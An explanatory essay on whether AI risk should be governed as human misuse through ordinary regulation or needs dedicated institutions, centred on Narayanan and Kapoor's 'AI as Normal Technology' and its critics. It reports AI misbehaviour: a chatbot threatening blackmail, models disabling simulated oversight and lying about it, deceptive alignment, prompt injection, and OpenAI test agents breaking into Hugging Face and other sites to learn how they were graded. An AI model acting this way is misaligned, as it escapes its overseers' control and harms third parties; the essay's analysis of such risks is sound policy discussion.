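# Whether AI risk will be governed as human misuse or needs its own institutions and movement

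## The two forecasts and what would tell them apart

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software and summarise research. Increasingly, they also carry out long computer jobs as AI agents, which pursue a user's goal on their own over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Few people who study these systems deny that they can do damage. The disagreement is about what kind of damage to expect and what government action will deal with it.

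One forecast, the misuse view, is that AI is a powerful tool and most of the serious harm will come from people who mean to do harm with it. Societies have long governed such tools by prosecuting abusers, holding manufacturers liable for defects, and leaving safety rules to agencies that already know the industry. This is ordinary regulation, carried out by existing agencies through normal procedures, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued at length for relying on it. The strongest version of the misuse view allows for AI systems failing in ways nobody intended, as long as the accidents stay small enough for governments to learn from them. Boilers and aircraft failed that way too, and ordinary regulation made them safer one accident at a time. On this view, nobody has to run a campaign either, because voters and officials notice harm and respond to it.

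People who hold the loss-of-control view worry instead about a system that acts in ways neither its maker nor its user wants and is capable enough to resist correction. If that happens, there may be no culprit to arrest, and the first bad accident may be too large to learn from. They therefore want rules in force before any harm occurs, and dedicated institutions to apply them. These would be public bodies or treaties that governments create specifically for risks from advanced AI, with staff who can inspect the work of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). People who hold this view doubt that governments will create such institutions without pressure, because the danger is hard to see in advance and the companies have strong commercial reasons to continue. So they argue for a safety movement of researchers, funders, campaign groups and signatories who organise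 around catastrophic risk from AI, including human extinction.

Each forecast answers four questions: where the harm comes from, what the rules cover, which bodies apply them, and what makes governments act. The answers usually appear together, but none logically requires the others. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence on one question as though it settled the other three.

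### Terms

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, a scammer clones a young man's voice, calls his grandmother and asks her to wire bail money.

A *dual-use technology* has both ordinary beneficial uses and seriously harmful ones. A coding assistant that repairs a shop's website can also help write malware. The term usually appears in arguments for the misuse view, but it describes only what a technology can do, not whether a person or the system itself would cause the harm.

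*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", although nobody had designed it to make threats.

*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer and its user, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an office agent told to delete duplicate files might start deleting the originals and keep going despite its owner's attempts to stop it, until somebody cuts off its access. The threatening chatbot was misaligned but not out of control, because its developer could still change it.

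Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that its operators need three days to shut down meets the everyday definition but not theirs. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

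### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

The same experts divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control. Systemic risks, such as job losses or a decline in people's critical thinking, arise from widespread adoption, even when no one misuses the AI and it works as intended. Neither forecast is much help with these systemic risks.

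Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, in the same category as a chatbot's arithmetic errors. That may reassure people who favour ordinary regulation, since product law has long dealt with malfunctions. Their account of expert opinion is less reassuring. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

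They name three conditions that would have to hold together: the system is capable enough, it tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI system can access and is permitted to do. Existing regulators have the most influence over this third condition. A financial or energy regulator can restrict what any software may do inside a bank or a power grid without taking a position on machine intentions.

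By the paper's own account, its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and two of its examples could count as both misuse and loss of control. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes. The case involves both a wrongdoer and an agent that has escaped its user's control. Someone might also deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people ought to have less of it, which would start as misuse and could become loss of control.

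The evidence for the two kinds of harm differs in quality. Voice-cloning fraud has documented victims and a rising count of incidents. For loss of control, the experts had mostly laboratory work, such as tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They concluded, from evidence predating December 2025, that current systems could not cause loss of control in their strong sense of the term. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and anyone repeating that conclusion now should first consider the case.

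### Reform, Orthodox and the law already on the books

The contrast between the two forecasts predates all of these incidents. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, drew a version of it in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), during a year's visit to OpenAI. Alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Aaronson joked that if the field was a religion, as its critics claimed, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch alongside the Orthodox one of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

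In his account, the Orthodox worry almost entirely about a misaligned AI agent that deceives people while working to destroy them. Reform believers accept that this could happen, but they worry at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon, and they expect that danger to become existential much earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, answering for the Orthodox side in the comments, accepted this part of the description but disputed the size of the risks. He guessed that weaponised AI might pose an existential risk perhaps a year before misaligned AI did, with about a 5% chance that people would destroy the world during that year. He put the risk from misaligned systems much higher. These are rough figures from a blog comment, but they show that the two men disagreed about the timing and size of the dangers, both of which they thought were real.

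Aaronson's list also breaks up the bundle of four answers, because fear of loss of control did not go with faith in a mass movement in the alignment field of 2022. The Reform side, which focused on misuse, thought winning over a broad public was close to a moral duty. The Orthodox, who feared loss of control most, saw limited value in public outreach. Kokotajlo's version of the Orthodox view was that the public would follow the experts, as it does on vaccines, and could influence the laboratories only slowly. One commenter objected that Aaronson's eight points split the real groups of opinion instead of separating them from each other. Another scored himself as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one.

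Unlike Aaronson, Marc Andreessen claimed in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that existing law was enough. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, so he has a financial stake in the answer. Of the five fears about AI he considered, he accepted only one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He dismissed the other four, including the fear that AI would kill everyone. He thought banning AI was hopeless because it consists of mathematics and code, which only a worldwide tyranny could suppress. But he pointed out that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes. He knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was still legal, and he thought legislators could ban one if it turned up. He wanted the authorities to prevent such crimes where they could and prosecute the rest, and he wanted the same AI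 systems used to defend against hackers, terrorists and disease.

But Andreessen sounded more like his opponents about what moves governments. He told Fortune (2023) that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels and was driving demands for new laws. If he was right, organised alarm moves governments. The researcher Matthew Barnett, by contrast, forecast that year that governments would regulate AI without much of a push.

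Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, combines the answers in another way, giving the loss-of-control answer about the source of harm and the ordinary-politics answer about what makes states act. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he treats deception by AI models as a danger supported by empirical evidence, and he wants an international agreement, which would be a dedicated institution. He expects national self-interest to produce that agreement as the evidence builds up, because each country wants the others to follow rules, and he cites the management of nuclear risks as the precedent.

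Governments also mix the two approaches. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of national-security concerns about their cyber capabilities. The concern was probably about misuse, but officials went to the developer before release instead of waiting to prosecute hackers.

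### Why a human wrongdoer matters to law

Andreessen's argument leans on criminal law, and criminal law leans on there being a person to blame. For serious offences, courts generally convict only someone who did the forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, which means intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. Deterrence needs someone who weighs consequences. Economists write the idea as an inequality: a would-be offender holds back when

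p × s > g

where *p* is the chance that the police catch him and a court convicts him, *s* is what the sentence would cost him, and *g* is what he stands to gain. Legislators can raise *s*, and better policing raises *p*. Punishment, finally, has to fall on somebody with money or liberty to lose.

The inequality doesn't apply when the offender is an AI agent, because the agent has no property or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but that is a repair rather than a punishment, and it protects the public from other systems only if their developers apply the same fix. Threatening to shut the agent down might make matters worse, since Bengio and colleagues list concealment and resistance to shutdown among the things a misaligned system might do. The people who built the agent may also have had no criminal intent. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which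 researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong lesson from training that looked sound, and no one had committed a crime.

Ordinary law can still deal with such harm. Someone injured by an exploding kettle doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer intended the harm. They have to show a defect under product liability, or a lack of reasonable care under negligence. In either case, the prospect of paying damages gives the manufacturer a reason to build safer kettles. Aviation and medicines regulators go further and require evidence of safety before they approve an aircraft or a drug.

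Two difficulties remain when the product is an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to assign liability for what agents do, particularly when several interact and nobody can tell where the failure began. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, however many people might die. The two views differ on how large AI accidents could be. The lack of a wrongdoer is only an inconvenience if courts and insurers can handle the accidents. If accidents could be too large for them, somebody has to act beforehand, and the question is then whether existing agencies could do so.

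Deterrence can also fail when there is a wrongdoer. Many tools for faking voices and images are free or cheap and can be used anonymously. Victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it, and investigators struggle to trace the content to its maker, especially if it came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Andreessen may be right that nearly every bad use is already illegal, but those laws set *s* and leave *p* close to zero for a careful offender. This is perhaps why he wanted AI used for defence as well as prosecution.

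### The four questions as a test

Applied to a particular law, institute or break-in, the four questions have answers that one can check.

1. *Where does the harm come from?* The facts to establish are whether anyone intended it and whether the developer and user could readily have stopped it. A tally of incidents helps less than one might hope. Fraud is common and catastrophes are rare, so both views predict a record full of fraudsters.
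2. *What do the rules cover?* Legislators can punish what a person does with a model, or they can place duties on the company that trains it before anyone has misused it. Duties on developers fit either view, since the same round of testing can look for help to bomb-makers and for attempts to evade oversight. One has to read which dangers the text names.
3. *Which bodies apply them?* Courts, prosecutors and existing agencies fit the misuse view, and a new institute or treaty body fits the other. The name on the door is a poor guide, because staff at a new AI institute may spend most of their time on cybercrime.
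4. *What made the government act?* This is the hardest to answer, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A law that follows a scandal suggests ordinary politics, and a law that follows a long campaign suggests a movement. Often both came first, and then the evidence has to come from who drafted the text, who lobbied for it and what its sponsors said at the time.

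## AI as Normal Technology: the case for ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform economies over decades, as those did. They think governments can manage AI without drastic new powers, and they reject the idea that it is a separate species that people will struggle to contain. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, took "normal technology" to mean that people can control AI "through normal order".

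Andreessen thought existing law already covered every bad use of AI he knew of, but Narayanan and Kapoor call for transparency rules for developers, compulsory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies build it, and they prefer several regulators to a single AI authority. They worry less about catastrophe than about inequality, mass surveillance and job losses, which they expect when people and companies use AI to advance their own interests.

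### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about accidents rests on how slowly organisations adopt AI. A better language model can appear overnight, but companies then have to build products around it, and customers have to change how they work. These steps take years, and longest where mistakes can kill people. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly relying on doctors having already suspected it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures are hard to catch in testing, which is a major reason hospitals and similar users adopt complex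 models slowly. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often enforce this caution.

Competition can still lead companies to neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an old problem, familiar from steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Regulators have long dealt with it by making companies bear the cost of poor safety through inspections, liability or labelling. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while the more careful Waymo took the lead. They think safety explains much of the difference.

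The car example covers only a few companies, and the same essay gives social media as a counterexample. Social media companies also raced, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually tell when a faulty car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about which harms, if any, recommendation algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Even on their account, ordinary regulation therefore works best where someone can establish what caused the harm.

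### Why a model cannot sort good requests from bad

Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They therefore need a separate argument about misuse. It begins with phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving up a password or other credentials.

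In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker targets employees of a large company. He scans social media profiles to find people who have posted personal details, has a language model write each of them a tailored message, and uses the stolen credentials to get into their accounts. Much of this is ordinary office work, since recruiters also scan profiles and marketers also write persuasive emails. The criminal purpose lies in how the attacker combines the steps, which he does in his own code, outside the model. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows whether it is for marketing or theft.

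Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this weakness is inherent. A model strict enough to refuse to write phishing emails would also refuse legitimate marketing emails, and a more permissive model would write both. Giving the model more information about users, such as their personal data, could make their intentions easier to judge. But this would violate least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create a new store of private data that could be stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor would still keep refusal training because it reduces offensive output and deters casual abusers.

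"AI as Normal Technology" would place the main defences downstream of the model, where an attack meets its target. The defences against phishing include email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. Security engineers developed all of these against human attackers, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Defending against other cyberattacks means finding and repairing software flaws sooner. Defending against biological weapons means controlling who can buy the materials and screening orders for synthetic genes.

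AI also helps engineers find security flaws. Google added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program large amounts of unexpected input to see what breaks, and found more potential security problems in open-source software as a result. A model that refuses to look for flaws can't help the engineers who want to fix them, while a determined attacker can train their own model.

Phishing suits this argument unusually well because each step has so many innocent uses. A request for a working attack on a particular power station has a much clearer purpose, and few people have a good reason to make it. Refusing such requests might prevent more harm than refusing to help with emails, although an attacker could still break the request into innocent-looking pieces.

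### Asteroids, nuclear war and paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment separately from misuse because no criminal is involved when a system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements settled whether the asteroid was on course. They contrast this with a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade, where the outcome depends on events that have yet to happen and more observation is unlikely to settle it in advance.

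Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk may be zero because AI systems have to prove themselves on small tasks before anyone trusts them with large ones. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the order literally, acquires power to carry it out, and eventually turns the resources that people need to live into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a system that much responsibility. If a robot sent out to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

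This reply fails if a system behaves well during its trial period and badly afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider it an important engineering problem and think developers have the advantage, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

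They also refuse to set policy by estimated probabilities. In the usual calculation, a precaution is worth its cost when

q × L > c

where *q* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would bring and *c* is what the precaution costs. An insurer can estimate *q* for car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work it out from the deck. For an AI catastrophe there is no comparable record and no precise model, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add a principle of liberal democracy: the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would spend money on research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty, and hold off on drastic restrictions.

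In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts an asteroid with nuclear war and then likens AI to the wrong one. She thinks AI is much more like nuclear war, because how it turns out will depend on billions of decisions about where to deploy it, on hostile users and on behaviour that emerges along the way. She also argues that the possible loss is so large that it can outweigh a low probability.

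The choice between acting and waiting depends on something that both sides leave out of this exchange. Suppose that research will eventually show whether the danger is real, and that a precaution taken in time would prevent it. Acting now costs *c*. If *r* is the chance that a real disaster arrives before the answer does, the expected cost of waiting is

q × (r × L + (1 − r) × c)

With YR4, *r* was close to zero, because the measurements came years before any possible impact. Waiting then costs only *q × c*, which is always less than *c*, so the astronomers were right to keep measuring. When *L* is enormous, even a modest *r* reverses the result. Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But it shows that calling a risk speculative doesn't justify waiting unless there is also reason to expect the evidence before the disaster.

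### One set of defences for two dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor are relaxed about the uncertainty partly because they expect the same defences to work against both dangers. They split the feared sequence into two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to treat the first step as unavoidable and try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining power.

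Much of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends is standard engineering. Operators can give an agent only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it as it works, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. Hardening infrastructure outside the system, for example by patching servers, protects equally against an agent acting on its own and a criminal using a chatbot.

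If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, whether harm comes from human misuse or from the AI itself matters much less to policy than the dispute suggests. A government could pay for better security without resolving the argument about machine intentions, and it would be protected either way. It would have little reason to create a dedicated institution for loss of control.

Defenses against human misuse only partly overlap with those needed against AI agents. Punishment deters many criminals but not AI agents, so filters and patches would have to withstand attacks that the law now discourages. A phisher also has to get into a company from outside, while a developer's own agent already runs on the developer's computers, with whatever access the developer has granted it. Protection against that agent therefore depends mostly on internal controls, and so on whether the developer chooses to use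 them.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor call their overall strategy resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They sort the policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect if AI became a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, equitable labour markets | Would still help |
| Groundwork for defences and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Would still help |
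| Defences that are useful whatever happens to AI | Early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, incentives for defenders to use AI | Would still help |
| Wider access and dispersed control | Open model releases, market competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make the system harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on both sides can agree on everything in the first three rows. They advise governments to pursue the last group too, but cautiously, and to prepare to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. This advice has a flaw for open models, because a government can reverse its policy on future releases but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point when explaining why supporters of nonproliferation want to ban open releases.

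Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or prohibit open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these measures can last. Malicious developers would ignore the licence requirement. Many organisations have already published the knowledge needed to build capable models, and states can easily afford to train one. Training costs also keep falling, so inspectors would have to monitor more and more data centres.

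"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would do harm even where it worked. With only a few models on the market, thousands of products would share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did in the 2000s when worms spread through them. Safety research would depend on the few companies whose staff had full access to the best models. Governments that relied on keeping a capability scarce would be badly prepared when somebody leaked or stole it. Concentrating control over AI might also help create the powerful, autonomous systems that nonproliferation is meant to prevent.

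The two strategies conflict most sharply over whether powerful AI should be concentrated. People who fear a superintelligence want powerful AI in few hands, where governments can watch it, while those who fear terrorists, monopolists and authoritarian governments want it spread widely enough for everybody to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work. They recommend policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if their own assumptions were wrong. Most of their resilience policies meet that standard, though open releases are the obvious exception.

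### Thompson's objection and the marks of an extraordinary intervention

A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, and concluded that it is not. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, he accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, because employment and growth still looked ordinary. He disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about its dangers. AI models acquire abilities their developers didn't foresee, some of them useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thought this set AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies. He could understand either treating AI as normal and letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and adopting "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies selling products the government considers too dangerous.

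Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor did. They gave three marks, and the more of them a measure has, the stronger its justification must be:

- It is precautionary. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive remedy is available.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might abuse.
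- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They apply the standard with some flexibility. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they rank a rumoured order on voluntary testing before release low on the scale because it might give defenders time to prepare. They object to the further restrictions they think this logic leads to. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that makes nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, and openly available models trail the best ones by only months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop.

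That is a fair question, but as an objection to Thompson it relies partly on proposals he never made. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that his essay is vague about the restrictions he has in mind, and that they filled in the details themselves.

### Licensing each model release

The marks can be applied, for example, to a hypothetical licensing law that would bar a frontier developer from releasing a new model until a federal agency approved it.

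Such a law would be precautionary, since the agency could block a model that had never hurt anyone. Governments routinely do this with other products. Regulators approve many medical devices before hospitals can buy them, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of devices as one of the existing checks on AI. But an agency can judge a heart monitor by a known purpose that its maker can test, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them unknown when the developer releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be impossible for developers to take responsibility for all of them.

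Whether the law burdens the wrong people depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the agency is worried about hackers, the company and its honest customers bear the burden of what criminals might do. If it is worried about loss of control, the company shares responsibility for the danger, because it built the agent, chose its access and decided how closely to watch it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. By their own standard, a rule about how developers contain their agents is less extraordinary than a rule to keep useful tools away from hackers.

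Whether a licence bypasses normal procedure depends on how the government imposes it. A statute debated in Congress, with a right of appeal to the courts, would follow normal procedure, but a president who imposed the same requirement alone under the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry, would bypass much of it. The same licensing scheme could therefore have one of the marks or all three. A licence to release a model would also do nothing about an agent that escapes while the developer is still testing it.

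### Encryption and bomb recipes

Encryption is one of the two American precedents Narayanan and Kapoor use to support their caution. As encryption software spread, federal officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications from the police. The government controlled its export, proposed compulsory backdoors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation under an arms export law into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

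The other precedent is a bill on bomb-making instructions that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft was precautionary. It would have criminalized distributing any information on the internet about how to make a bomb, so it would have applied to chemistry teachers as well as terrorists. The bill still went through the normal, slow legislative process, which in this case removed most of the draft's flaws. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

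Encryption is the weaker guide to AI. Officials feared losing a source of evidence, a serious loss but one the police could work around, and they had time to find out that they were wrong. The precedent shows that governments overreact to dual-use technologies and that the overreaction can do great harm, but it is little help in judging a technology whose first large failure might be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that history also contains counterexamples. Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

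Narayanan and Kapoor find more encouragement in computer security. Fuzzers and similar tools have long searched for software flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. The early years were still rough. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government action would plausibly have reduced the damage. They expect another rough transition with AI, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk.

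### Why governments have underinvested in resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments' record of funding resilience is "underwhelming", and they blame the way American government works. Resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and businesses to improve their defences. Decades of added procedure have given many people the power to block such action. By contrast, the president alone can restrict a few AI companies, and doing so has moral appeal because it places the burden on the firms that created the risk.

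Both camps agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but when they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on these. On cybersecurity, the best sign of progress they could cite was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination. They warned that policymakers would either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

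This admission weakens their case as a forecast more than as advice. Ordinary regulation may well be the better policy and still not happen. The misuse view usually also predicts that governments will respond to harm without much pressure, but two of its best defenders couldn't point to much of a response on resilience, the policy they care about most.

### A test of the 2025 predictions

oliviahelens attacks the argument from slow adoption directly. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that institutions will absorb AI slowly, she writes, but that is a fact about institutions and reveals little about what they are absorbing. A slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. The Knight First Amendment Institute reply gives a partial answer, since it separates the forecast about jobs from the argument about misuse. The argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more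 from AI, and on how well society prepares.

She also disputes that organisations will withhold serious responsibility from a system until it has proved reliable. Developers are racing, and many of the people involved believe the only safe outcome is for a careful company to win, so even careful companies have a reason to hurry. She adds that the US armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is classified. This exclusion answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves a large and dangerous use of AI outside their theory.

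Some of her evidence concerns two testable predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. oliviahelens cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and, on a simple projection, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. She also cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, usually beat people in one-on-one debates. Neither result refutes the predictions as worded, because the best forecasters were still ahead and losing a debate doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests. But if the projection is right, the forecasting prediction is likely to fail soon.

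### Whether failures stay local and recoverable

A deeper objection is that downstream defences, such as email filters and patches, work well only if each failure hurts a limited number of people and the rest of society can repair the damage and learn from it. The robot that steals paperclips fits this description. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most accidents to fit it too, and compare AI in civilian use to nuclear power, where the effects of poor safety fall mainly on the country responsible.

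"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) allows for exceptions. A company could become so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. The essay proposes preventing such concentration. It also considers an agent that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself, which it classes as misalignment. Here it relies again on downstream defences, detecting deception, and the expectation that nobody will give an unproven system much power.

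Hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how a test was grading them. The harm came during testing, before any customer had used the system, so slow adoption offered no protection. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged underestimating how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how quickly it could become good at hacking in particular.

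They did not concede the larger argument. They agreed with security specialists that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but they didn't think old security practices would be enough as agents improve. They called for research into better control, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and internal governance standards that would force companies to adopt them. They would still put additional funding into controlling agents rather than aligning them. They also rejected the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, preferring to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each.

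Two writers on environmental risk, who disclaim any expertise in AI, reached a similar view in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They found the agents' behaviour concerning, but expected the necessary measures to be "less sweeping or novel" than the loudest people on either side suggested.

The break-in is also good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nonproliferation hurts defenders. According to Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models in its defence and turned to Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made the American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. TechCentral.ie also reported that Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. But this is a single case, and the attack came from inside the company that owned the restricted model.

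Kapoor and Narayanan rely on what they call the continuity hypothesis to argue that future failures will be recoverable. They argue that rogue behaviour became visible while agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and that the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. In the waiting formula, they are claiming that *r* is low because evidence will keep arriving before a disaster.

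Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in, doubts it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as unsure that anyone will get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late", because later swarms of agents could hide better and companies could paper over the problem. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is more alarmed. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He thinks an AI system could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027, and that shutting it down would be harder than it sounds.

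One visible failure is consistent with both accounts. Later failures should stay small and easy to spot if continuity holds, but become harder to detect if Cotra is right. The way the summer's incidents came to light is only partly reassuring. People did find out, as the continuity hypothesis predicts, but in two cases they didn't hear it first from OpenAI. Reuters reported the hack of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents before the company acknowledged it, and outside researchers uncovered the agents' raid on RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry.

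Kapoor and Narayanan also credited the safety community with keeping up pressure on AI companies. They had described the public reaction as a reason for optimism, and by their own account, an organised movement helped produce it.

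## A treaty against superintelligence: the case for dedicated institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan hope that public pressure will make AI companies contain their agents better. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Aaronson placed on the Orthodox side of the alignment field, want governments to stop the companies from building much more capable systems. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states in banning superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ban would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

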